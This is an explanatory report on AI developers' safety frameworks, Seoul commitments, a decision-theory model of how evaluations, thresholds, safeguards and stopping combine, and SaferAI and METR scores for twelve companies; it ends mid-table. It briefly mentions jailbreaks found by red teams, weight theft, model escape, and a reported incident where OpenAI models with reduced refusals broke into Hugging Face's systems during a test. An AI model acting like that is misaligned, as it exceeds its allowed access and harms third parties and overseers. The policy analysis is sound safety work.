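# Partial adoption of AI safety frameworks and the protection it loses

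## What a safety framework contains and what partial adoption means

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will manage severe risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The developer describes how it will test for dangerous capabilities, what results would count as too dangerous, what protections would then apply and when it would stop. Many developers have adopted only some of these parts, and how much protection is lost depends on how much the parts they kept rely on those they left out.

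The policies cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or beat the most capable ones in existence. That threshold rises as models improve, so Claude 2, Anthropic's frontier model in 2023, would fall far short of it today. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

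### Why developers began publishing frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework on September 19, 2023. It mainly addressed the problem of when to add heavy security. Anthropic (2023) judged that Claude 2 could sometimes give information about bioweapons that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to add much danger. It also saw a real risk that the next generation of models would be more dangerous. Heavy security around Claude 2 would have been expensive and given little protection, but it would have been too late to start building it once a dangerous model appeared.

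Anthropic tied its safety commitments to its models' capabilities. It modeled them on biosafety levels, which require laboratories to handle more dangerous pathogens in stricter containment, and it committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures were inadequate for its models' capabilities. The analogy was loose, as the company admitted, because the upper AI levels covered systems nobody had built, whereas even the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens. Anthropic therefore defined the levels for its current and next models and promised to define each later level before it was needed.

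Much of the thinking came from the researcher Paul Christiano and from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals. A week after Anthropic's release, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gave political and practical reasons for adopting such policies. People who think AI is extremely dangerous and people who think it is too early to worry can both accept a rule that applies only if a dangerous capability appears, provided the tests are accurate. Writing a policy also makes a company work out which protections it lacks, and gives regulators a trial run of rules they might later impose. METR did not expect voluntary policies to contain the risk, and offered them as a first step rather than a substitute for regulation.

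Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy its policy, and they did. OpenAI (2023) dated its first framework December 18 of the same year, and Google DeepMind followed. Anthropic (2026) credited its policy with this spread and with pushing its own staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own work, but the copying is on the public record.

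### What the Seoul commitments asked for

Only a few companies had published safety frameworks before May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments secured a pledge from sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) emphasizes that the signatories included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

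The pledge, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is fairly exact about what belongs in a framework. Signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models across the whole life cycle, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how they would keep risk below those thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one. If no protection could keep the risk below the thresholds, they agreed not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

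The pledge is softer on accountability. Companies promised to assign roles and resources internally and to be open about how they carry out their commitments. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, which a company could do by stating that no outsiders take part.

The pledge was voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published policy as of December 2025. Some of what was pledged has since become law. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR notes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) released a separate document on how its practices align with the California statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

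### The five working parts

A complete framework has five parts, which correspond closely to the components METR proposed in 2023.

| Part | What it is | METR's term in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do or tends to do, aimed at finding dangerous capabilities or behaviour | Evaluation |
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, that trigger a response | Limits |
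| Safeguards | Measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as misuse filters, monitoring and security for the model's weights | Protections |
| Stop commitment | A promise to halt training, internal use or release if the required safeguards are not in place | Response |
| Outside checks | Review or enforcement by someone the developer does not control | Accountability |

A threshold and a test score are easy to confuse. The threshold describes something the model could do in the world. For instance, at the level OpenAI calls High, a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A score on a biology test is only evidence, and sometimes poor evidence, about whether the model has reached that level.

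Safeguards are of two kinds because people can get at a dangerous capability in two ways. A user can ask the model for help, which developers counter with refusal training, filters and monitoring. Someone can also steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and then undo the refusal training. Even a perfect filter on the public product therefore gives little protection if the weights are easy to steal.

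A developer's commitment to stop has to cover training as well as release. Anthropic separated the risks of deploying a model from the risks of possessing it, such as theft or the model's escape during internal use. A promise to delay the launch addresses only the risks of deployment.

Outside checks are narrower than METR's "accountability", which also includes arrangements inside the company. A board committee may be useful, but it does not count as an outside check here because the developer appoints it.

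### The if-then commitment

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) combines thresholds, safeguards and the promise to stop in one commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it will delay release or development if it needs time to put them there. Capability X is the threshold, and protections Y are the safeguards. The promise to delay is the stop commitment, which turns the statement from a plan into a constraint on the developer.

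An if-then commitment needs evaluations to determine whether the "if" has come true and outside checks to confirm that the developer carried out the "then".

Carnegie's worked example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer may deploy such a model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. These restrictions don't apply to models without the capability, which is most of the approach's appeal.

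### One model through a complete framework

Suppose a developer is training a model called Alder under a complete framework. Alder and its results are invented, but the threshold is OpenAI's High level for biology, and the tests and safeguards follow Carnegie's example.

Partway through training, evaluators ask Alder a long set of biology and chemistry questions, and it does well. Answering questions is simple to test, but it is also much easier than coaching someone through making a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably far from the threshold. Alder's good result doesn't show whether it is close.

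The evaluators then run a slower trial, in which volunteers with basic technical training attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps of weapons production but involve a harmless organism. Half of them have Alder, and the other half have only search engines and textbooks. Specialists in improving model performance refine the prompts and connect extra tools beforehand, because a test that missed some of Alder's abilities would make it look safer than it is. The volunteers with Alder complete far more of the tasks.

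The evaluators pass this result to the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. (At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects.) Without a written threshold, they would have to argue about whether "far more of the tasks" was too much, with a launch approaching. With one, they only have to decide whether the result amounts to meaningful help for a novice. The trial can't fully answer that, because it used a harmless organism rather than a weapon. But the developer included a buffer, so that a model counts as having crossed the threshold once tests suggest it is close, and on that basis they declare the threshold reached.

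Two safeguards are now due: protection for the weights and a misuse filter. The weights need strong protection at once because they already exist and could be stolen before the launch. The security team is ready, having known for a year what this threshold would require. But when the developer gives the misuse filter to a red team, people who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, they find a jailbreak within days, a pattern of dialogue that gets Alder to ignore its restrictions.

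The red team's failure report triggers the stop commitment. The developer holds the release even though customers are waiting. It also suspends ordinary use by its own staff, as it would in METR's 2023 illustration. Engineers rebuild the filter, and the red team attacks again but gets nothing useful. If the weak point had been security, METR's advice would have been to lock down the weights as well as possible and train no more models of this kind until security was adequate.

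Before release, an outside reviewer reads the unredacted evidence. The reviewer asks whether the trial drew out Alder's best performance and whether the red team had enough time, since the company had reasons to go easy on both. If the answers are bad, a regulator with the power to block the launch will stop it for now, but a reviewer who can only publish an opinion leaves the company free to launch and accept the embarrassment. In this case the answers are good, so the developer releases Alder and tests it again when it adds new tools or when someone finds a better way of prompting it.

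On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation required stronger safeguards.

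### Four kinds of partial adoption

A developer falls short of a complete framework when a part is absent, vague, optional, or in force for only some models or stages. These labels describe what a company has promised, and it may do more than that. They also apply only to a particular version of a policy, which the company may later change. METR's index lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its April 2025 policy.

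When a safety framework lacks a part, the text usually doesn't mention the omission. METR, for example, found no capability thresholds in the policies of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. Occasionally a developer acknowledges the gap, as OpenAI does for models at the Critical level in biology. Its instruction begins "Until we have specified safeguards", which means the safeguards do not exist yet, and ends with an order to halt further development. The commitment to stop compensates for the missing safeguards. Nothing compensates for a missing threshold in the same way, because a developer without one has not said what would trigger a response.

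Vagueness is harder to spot, since the part appears to be there. Amazon has written that when a model crosses one of its thresholds, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards", which could mean anything from a light filter to a fortified data centre. A fair test of vagueness is whether two people who knew all the facts could still disagree about whether the company had kept its word. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the same problem where it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models are safe. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment, and explains that it cannot yet specify the right tests and protections in advance. That is a reasonable excuse, but it leaves the standard to be settled later, when the company will have the most to lose by stopping.

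Part of a framework can be precise but still optional. xAI has published a numerical limit for biology and chemistry, under which a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries before deployment, but it says only that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures. xAI thus specifies what it might do without committing to do it, while Amazon commits to act without specifying how. Commitments to stop can also be optional. Since rewriting its framework in February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay development in certain defined competitive situations, but in other situations it says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

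The last kind of shortfall is in coverage. For a model at the High level in biology, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse "before external deployment". Security controls apply earlier, but employees could use the model without the misuse safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy was broader because it counted internal use as deployment. Coverage can also vary by model. Anthropic now guarantees a full external review of a risk report only if the report has significant redactions and covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. The trust that helps oversee the company can request a review in other cases. When Anthropic introduced the rule in February 2026, none of its models yet required a review under it.

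## How the parts combine to reduce risk

An evaluation gives the developer information, which reduces risk only if somebody acts differently because of it. Decision theory provides a way to calculate what that information is worth, and a small extension of the method gives a rough estimate of how much protection each part of a framework adds.

### What a test is worth

In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard measured the value of information by how much it improves a decision. Work out how well the decision maker does on average if they see the result and then choose the best action. Then subtract how well they do on average if they have to choose without it:

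Value of a test = E[max over actions of E(U | action, result)] − max over actions of E(U | action)

Here U is how good the outcome is, E is an average weighted by probability, and the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing the model is worth +1 if it is safe and −5 if it is dangerous, and holding it back is worth 0. Without a test, releasing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, which is more than 0, so the developer releases the model. With a perfect test, the developer would release the model if it is safe and hold it back if it is dangerous. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average, so the test is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

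Now suppose the developer will launch on schedule whatever the test result. It gets 0.4 with or without the test, so the test is worth 0, even though it is as accurate as before.

We can use the same numbers to see why a developer needs a threshold. If d is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing is worth 1 − 6d, so the developer should hold the model whenever d is above one in six. If a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also raises a false alarm on half of the safe ones, d after an alarm is only one in six. That is the break-even point, so the alarm gives no reason to hold the model and the test is worth nothing. If the test raises a false alarm on only one in ten safe models, d after an alarm is one half. Holding is clearly right in that case, and the test is worth 0.36.

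A developer has to know which results would change its decision before it can tell whether a test is worth running. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that designers of safety evaluations start with the decision, such as whether to deploy a system that might help ordinary programmers attack critical infrastructure. They then work out how an attack might happen, which capabilities it would take, and at what level those capabilities become dangerous.

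A standard result in decision theory is that a free test can't hurt, on average, someone who draws the right conclusions from it. A developer that draws the wrong conclusions can end up worse off than with no test. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, so the developer would hold it if there were no test. The developer runs a weak test that catches only half of dangerous models, and it takes a pass as proof of safety. If releasing a safe model is worth 1 and releasing a dangerous one is worth −5, then releasing every model that passes is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = −0.05, slightly worse than never releasing. A developer that understood how weak the test was would hold a model that passed, because the model would still have about an 18% chance of being dangerous.

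### A simple model of harm averted

For a whole framework to prevent harm from a dangerous model, several things have to go right in sequence. A simple formula for the share of harm averted is:

Share averted = e × t × [s + (1 − s) × p]

In this formula, e is the probability that the evaluations detect the danger, t is the probability that detection triggers the rule, s is the probability that working safeguards are ready, and p is the probability that the company stops if they are not. The part in brackets is the probability of an adequate response, meaning that either the safeguards are ready or the company stops until they are.

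The values below are illustrative and don't describe any real developer.

| Framework | e | t | s | p | Share averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four elements | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| No safeguards ready | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| No stopping | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Detection rarely triggers the rule | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Neither safeguards nor stopping | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

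Most of the protection disappears when detection rarely triggers the rule, even though the tests are as good as before and the company is just as willing to stop. Removing the safeguards reduces protection very little here, but that result depends on the numbers. A developer with excellent safeguards (s = 0.9) and little willingness to stop (p = 0.3) would lose far more without them. The last row would be zero whatever the numbers, because tests and thresholds give no protection if there is no response.

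The formula also leaves out the benefits of releasing a model, which makes safeguards look less useful than they are. Stopping prevents the harm but also any good the model would have done, whereas working safeguards often let a company prevent the harm and still provide the benefits.

Outside checks have no separate term because they work by making the other parts more reliable. If a reviewer raised e, t and p from 0.8 to 0.9 each, the share averted would rise from 0.59 to 0.78.

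The value of e is somewhat doubtful, because detection is hardest when it would be most useful. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and estimate how dangerous an AI model is by the most severe danger the tests reveal. They assume that tests never overstate an AI model's abilities but often miss some of them, so the estimate is a lower bound.

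If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the probability of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold is 1 − exp(−kx), where k is the sensitivity of the tests and x is how far past the threshold the model has gone. This probability is 0 at the threshold and reaches 90% when kx is about 2.3, so tests twice as sensitive would reach 90% in half the distance. A developer can also set its threshold early, as the developer of the invented model Alder did, so that any delay in detection uses up this buffer rather than the safety margin.

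Bova and colleagues also ran simulations of how testing might go wrong. Competition between developers and uncertainty about the pace of progress can keep anyone from building good tests or keep people from acting on good results. In the formula, that means a low e or a low t.

### Why the weakest link matters

The multiplication in the formula resembles that in Kremer's (1993) *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which considers production processes in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the product. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather caused one kind, the O-rings, to malfunction. If each worker's skill is the share of the product's value that survives their task, the value of the finished product depends on all the skills multiplied together.

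In such a process, a developer can't make up for a missing threshold by running more evaluations. In the table's fourth row, where t is 0.1, perfect tests would raise the share averted only from 0.09 to 0.10, while raising t to 0.2 would double the share.

Kremer also showed that a firm gains most from a skilled worker in one task when its workers in the other tasks are skilled too. By the same logic, developers with the best evaluations would gain the most from fixing their thresholds. Raising t from 0.1 to 0.9 adds three times as much protection when e is 0.9 as when e is 0.3.

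Kremer's production line is an imperfect comparison because it has no backup, whereas a framework can have one. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company can still stop.

Safeguards that apply to every model avoid much of the problem, since they need no trigger. If the developer in the table used its safeguards on all its models, they would avert 0.6 of the harm, compared with 0.49 when it uses them only if a rule requires it. This would be true even if the developer had no evaluations, no thresholds and no intention of stopping. If it also promised to stop whenever tests showed that the safeguards weren't enough, the share would rise to about 0.89, which is more than the standard framework achieves.

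The drawback of safeguarding every model is that the developer would pay to protect models that don't need it, which is why Anthropic decided against heavy security for Claude 2 in 2023. Universal safeguards therefore make most sense where they are cheap or where the developer has little confidence in its own tests.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists have a precise test for whether two things reinforce each other, which comes from the work of Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), they used it to study factories that were moving from mass production to flexible production, with new equipment and new forms of organization. The test doesn't require quantities that vary smoothly, so it works for a commitment that a policy either contains or lacks.

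Two parts, A and B, are complements if adding A brings a larger gain when B is already in place:

f(A and B) − f(B alone) > f(A alone) − f(neither)

Here f is the result, which in this case is the share of harm averted. If the inequality runs the other way, the parts are substitutes. (Milgrom and Roberts also count the borderline case, in which the gains are equal, as complementary.)

With the table's numbers, adding evaluations gains 0.78 if their results usually trigger the rule, and nothing if they never do. Evaluations and thresholds are therefore complements, since neither has any value in the formula without the other.

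Safeguards and stopping are partly substitutes, because each can remove much of the risk that the other would. Adding safeguards gains 0.49 if the company never stops but only 0.05 if it usually does. Both complement evaluations and thresholds, which determine when the company uses them. The framework needs detection, a trigger and at least one response.

Safeguards and stopping may support each other more than the formula implies. A company that expects to delay its launch if its safeguards aren't ready has a strong reason to build them early. If it drops its promise to delay, it may also put less work into safeguards. If s fell from 0.6 to 0.3 as a result, the share averted would be 0.24 rather than 0.49. Nearly finished safeguards probably also make the promise easier to keep, because the company might have to stop for only a month rather than two years.

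Complementary practices may not work well when adopted one at a time. In *Complementarities and Systems*, Milgrom and Roberts (1994) applied this idea to foreign firms that copied single features of Japanese business and often got disappointing results. The features had worked in Japan because each made the others more effective. Milgrom and Roberts point out that each change can be a loss on its own even when all of them together are a large gain.

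A safety framework can have the same problem. Suppose the burden of adopting each of the four elements is equivalent to 0.05 of the harm at stake. A developer starting with none of them would be worse off after adding any one, and worse off still after adding any two, because no pair averts any harm. But adding evaluations, thresholds and stopping together would bring a net gain of 0.58. A developer that kept only the elements that brought an immediate net gain would never reach that combination.

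Milgrom and Roberts also warn that adopting only some features of a better system can make performance worse, a point related to the theorem of the second best in economics. The earlier example of a weak test that a developer mistakes for proof of safety illustrates this. The formula for harm averted can't represent such cases, because its lowest value is zero.

Evidence from business gives the theory some support. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Ennen and Richter, 2009) reviews 73 empirical studies of complements in organizations. Of these, 44 looked at interactions between a few individual factors, with mixed results for practices and policies. The other 29 compared whole systems, and in almost all of them, organizations with a complete set of complementary practices outperformed others.

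The harm formula suggests one reason studies of pairs might disagree. Evaluations and safeguards reinforce each other if detection triggers the rule, but if it never does, a researcher who varied only those two would find no interaction. Ennen and Richter similarly suggest that researchers who fail to find an expected effect may have missed some of the factors involved.

The review is only loosely relevant to AI safety. Over 90% of the studies it covered used firms as their main unit of analysis, none were experiments, and almost all compared organizations at a single point in time. Well-run firms may be more likely both to adopt complete systems and to succeed for other reasons. Still, the review gives some reason to judge a framework as a whole rather than by counting its parts.

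### When several parts fail together

The formula assumes that the parts fail independently, as Kremer assumed workers' mistakes did. That is doubtful for a safety framework, because a developer's tests, safeguards and decision to stop all depend on its judgement of what the model can do. An error in that judgement can make them fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the developer underestimates the model, its tests will probably be too easy and its safeguards too weak, and its managers will see no reason to stop.

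Suppose the developer misjudges its model one time in five, and nothing in the framework works in those cases. If the framework averts 78% of the harm the rest of the time, it averts about 62% overall. Better filters or firmer promises could never raise that above 80%. To exceed that limit, the developer would have to get better at judging its models or find some protection that didn't depend on its judgement.

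*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten protections that each fail one time in ten, where any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail in the same circumstances, the chance of disaster is still one in ten, the same as with a single protection.

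This arithmetic applies only to the parts of a framework that back each other up, as safeguards and stopping do. In the full framework, these two give an adequate response 96% of the time if their failures are independent. If the safeguards fail whenever the company fails to stop, the figure drops to 90%, and the share of harm averted is 0.73, the same as with no safeguards.

Evaluations and thresholds, by contrast, must both work for the framework to work. If each works 90% of the time, both work 81% of the time when their failures are independent and 90% of the time when they always fail together. So shared failures don't hurt this part of the framework, provided the individual success rates are right. The more serious worry is that a developer has estimated those rates from models it understood well, and they won't hold for one it has misjudged.

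Dung and Mai studied methods of training and designing models to behave safely, rather than company policies. They checked seven techniques against seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses but also differ notably. Two of the weaknesses they discuss could easily affect a company's framework. One is a sudden jump in capabilities, which could make tests, thresholds and safeguards outdated all at once. The other is unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety, which would affect both the quality of the safeguards and the decision to stop.

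They recommend that researchers often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over one that fails less often but in the same cases as the others. The same reasoning supports including an outside evaluator in a framework to form their own view of the model. An evaluator who designs new tests might catch a misjudgement that the developer's staff all share, but one who only checks the developer's calculations probably wouldn't.

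If a developer uses AI models to write tests, build safeguards and review the results, the models can introduce shared weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents running on 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program in three programming languages. Despite the variety of models, the versions had a substantial tendency to fail together. Other research cited in the paper found that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. These findings concern software and grading rather than safety frameworks, but they are a reason not to treat three checks by similar models as independent.

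In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal OpenAI test. The breach looks like a common-cause failure. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, and Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that on-call staff had received an alert on June 27 and decided that the evaluation could continue.

### People outside the company who use the results

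The formula counts only what the developer does, but other people can also act on an evaluation if the developer publishes it. A government might restrict the model, a customer might decline to connect it to sensitive systems, and researchers might start work on a defence. When Bova and colleagues modelled the use of test results, they had both governments and developers in mind.

Suppose a company detects a danger 90% of the time and never responds, but always publishes what it finds. If outsiders who read about the danger prevent the harm 20% of the time, the evaluations avert 18% of the harm, although the formula gives zero. Tests can also help a developer understand why a model is dangerous, predict later risks or study remedies, none of which Bova and colleagues tried to model.

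The value of exactly zero in the first example is therefore right for a developer that has already decided to launch, keeps its results to itself and learns nothing from them for next time, but it is too low for one that publishes them. How much too low depends partly on when the results are published. A report that comes out on launch day is too late for anyone to argue against the launch, though customers and governments can still use it to decide what they will let the model do.

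## How much of a full framework companies have published

The twelve companies with a published safety framework in December 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All of them had signed the Seoul pledge. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen since the summit, according to METR, so twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework as promised. But on the most detailed count available, the typical company had written down less than a fifth of what good risk management would require.

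### Companies without a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two other signatories, IBM and Samsung, are partial cases. IBM summarized its existing governance practices but didn't write a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

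Some of this information is from late 2025, but a later source covers two of the six companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on evidence up to June 3, 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework of their own.

Alibaba and DeepSeek haven't published a framework either, though they never signed the Seoul pledge. Along with Z.ai, they signed a set of Chinese commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Signatories agree to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed commitments of this kind as "generic and used only as a reference". That seems fair as a judgement of what outsiders can learn from them, since DeepSeek's signature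 doesn't show what result would make it hold back a model.

### How SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for a company that doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, for one that could hardly do better. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

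One researcher gave the initial scores in three of the four dimensions, and a second scored the fourth. Two others then checked that companies with similar wording had received similar scores. The scoring involves a lot of judgement, since the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is blurry. But SaferAI published more than 100,000 words explaining its reasons for every score, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

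The four dimensions count equally:

- Risk identification covers which dangers the company looks for, and whether it has worked out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and what thresholds it sets. The policy on halting development also belongs here.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards, and the continuing tests of models and safeguards.
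- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks.

In the table, the last column shows how many of nine common elements METR found in each policy in its December 2025 comparison.

| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Elements found by METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 9 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 9 |
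| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 9 |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 9 |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 8 |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 6 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 5 |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 7 |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 5 |
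| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 4 |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | |

No company reached 50% in any dimension, although Anthropic came within a percentage point of it in governance. The companies building the most capable models did not consistently publish stronger governance measures. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored below the governance median, while G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, came second.

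In one respect, these percentages look worse than they are, because SaferAI deliberately chose an aspirational standard. Full marks describe what industries with decades of practice would expect. A score of 18% means that a nuclear power regulator would find most of the expected documentation missing. It doesn't measure how much risk the company has removed.

SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which it disclosed, because it helped write G42's framework. People who help write a framework are likely to include what they would later give marks for, so I would discount G42's third place somewhat.

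The overall median is 18% with or without G42, so the conflict doesn't change the main finding. It matters more for the peer ceiling in the table's last row, because G42 has the top score on several criteria.

### The peer ceiling

SaferAI took the highest score that any company earned on each criterion and combined these scores with the usual weights to find out how much of the shortfall companies could fix by copying each other. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every point would score 54%, three times the median.

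Companies have adopted different parts of a full governance system. Microsoft gives named senior executives authority over risk decisions. G42 has a risk committee that includes its general counsel and its head of technology risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models, and OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. No company has all five arrangements, but each exists at some company, and a company could adopt all five without any new research.

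The ceiling is much lower in risk analysis, at 39%. SaferAI suggests that nobody has worked out good methods for risk analysis yet, whereas mature governance practices exist and companies don't use them. This is plausible, since setting up a risk committee is ordinary corporate work, but it isn't obvious how anyone would estimate the probability of an attack that has never happened. None of the twelve companies states how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable.

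If the median company copied the best-scoring company on each criterion, it would close about 44% of its gap to full marks. That figure is encouraging but probably a little too optimistic, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI treats as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). SaferAI points out that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write. A company that is nowhere near building an extremely dangerous model gives up little by promising to handle one in a certain way. An arrangement that suits one company also might not work at another.

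### Which parts are usually present

METR asked a simpler question than SaferAI did, namely whether a policy contains each element at all.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
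| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

By this count, the frameworks look fairly complete. Of 108 possible entries (nine elements for each of twelve companies), 89 are present, or 82%. Six companies have all nine elements, but SaferAI scored those six between 18% and 34%.

METR's and SaferAI's results are compatible because METR credits a company for including an element, while SaferAI scores how much the company commits to. The difference is clearest for accountability. All twelve policies address it, but the median governance score is 20%. Most of the gaps in published frameworks are therefore within elements the frameworks appear to cover.

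Some of the elements that every company includes are among the easiest to promise, such as changing the policy as the science improves. The elements near the bottom of the table are harder to commit to, since drawing out a model's full capabilities takes skilled staff and computing time, and halting development could put a company behind its competitors.

In SaferAI's scoring, ten of the twelve companies earned at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether a model goes ahead, making this one of the better-covered subjects. Most companies name two to four areas of danger, usually including cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, but they are less good at explaining why they chose those areas. Cohere is a partial exception, since it explicitly rejects the risk of self-replicating AI on the grounds that research on it is immature.

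Only Meta and xAI scored above 30% for working out how a danger might turn into harm. Meta describes scenarios, such as an AI model carrying out an entire attack on a well-defended corporate network, and lists capabilities that would make each one possible. Without scenarios like these, it is hard to know what to test for.

The published frameworks include almost no search for unknown dangers, and no company scored above 10% on it. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI included a workstream for finding new categories of risk and admitted that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. The later version has no equivalent. This omission would weaken the first step of the chain in the previous section's formula, since a company is unlikely to detect a danger it has never thought to test for.

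Dedicated risk management jobs are rare too. The median score is zero both for having an executive risk officer and for having a management risk committee. The median score for measures against loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes, is 6%, the lowest for any kind of safeguard. Thresholds are common, but few companies state them as numbers, and most commitments to stop or to accept outside audits are hedged.

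### What the scores leave out

SaferAI scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, so a company with careful staff but a vague policy would score badly. A company can also write a good policy and ignore it. SaferAI notes that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a published summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

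A company that fully follows its policy might still be unsafe, because the policy's provisions may be inadequate. For example, a capability threshold can be clear but so high that a dangerous model falls below it. SaferAI checked whether provisions exist, not how good they are. It acknowledges this, and says only that closing the gap would be a substantial improvement if better frameworks go along with lower risk.

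The weighted average causes a different problem, because adding the elements together lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. That doesn't happen in a chain of elements that depend on each other. Suppose two companies, Birch and Cedar, have the same average score for the four elements in the earlier formula, and assume, very crudely, that an element with a score of 90% works 90% of the time.

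| Company | Evaluations | Thresholds | Safeguards | Stopping | Average score | Share of harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 74% |
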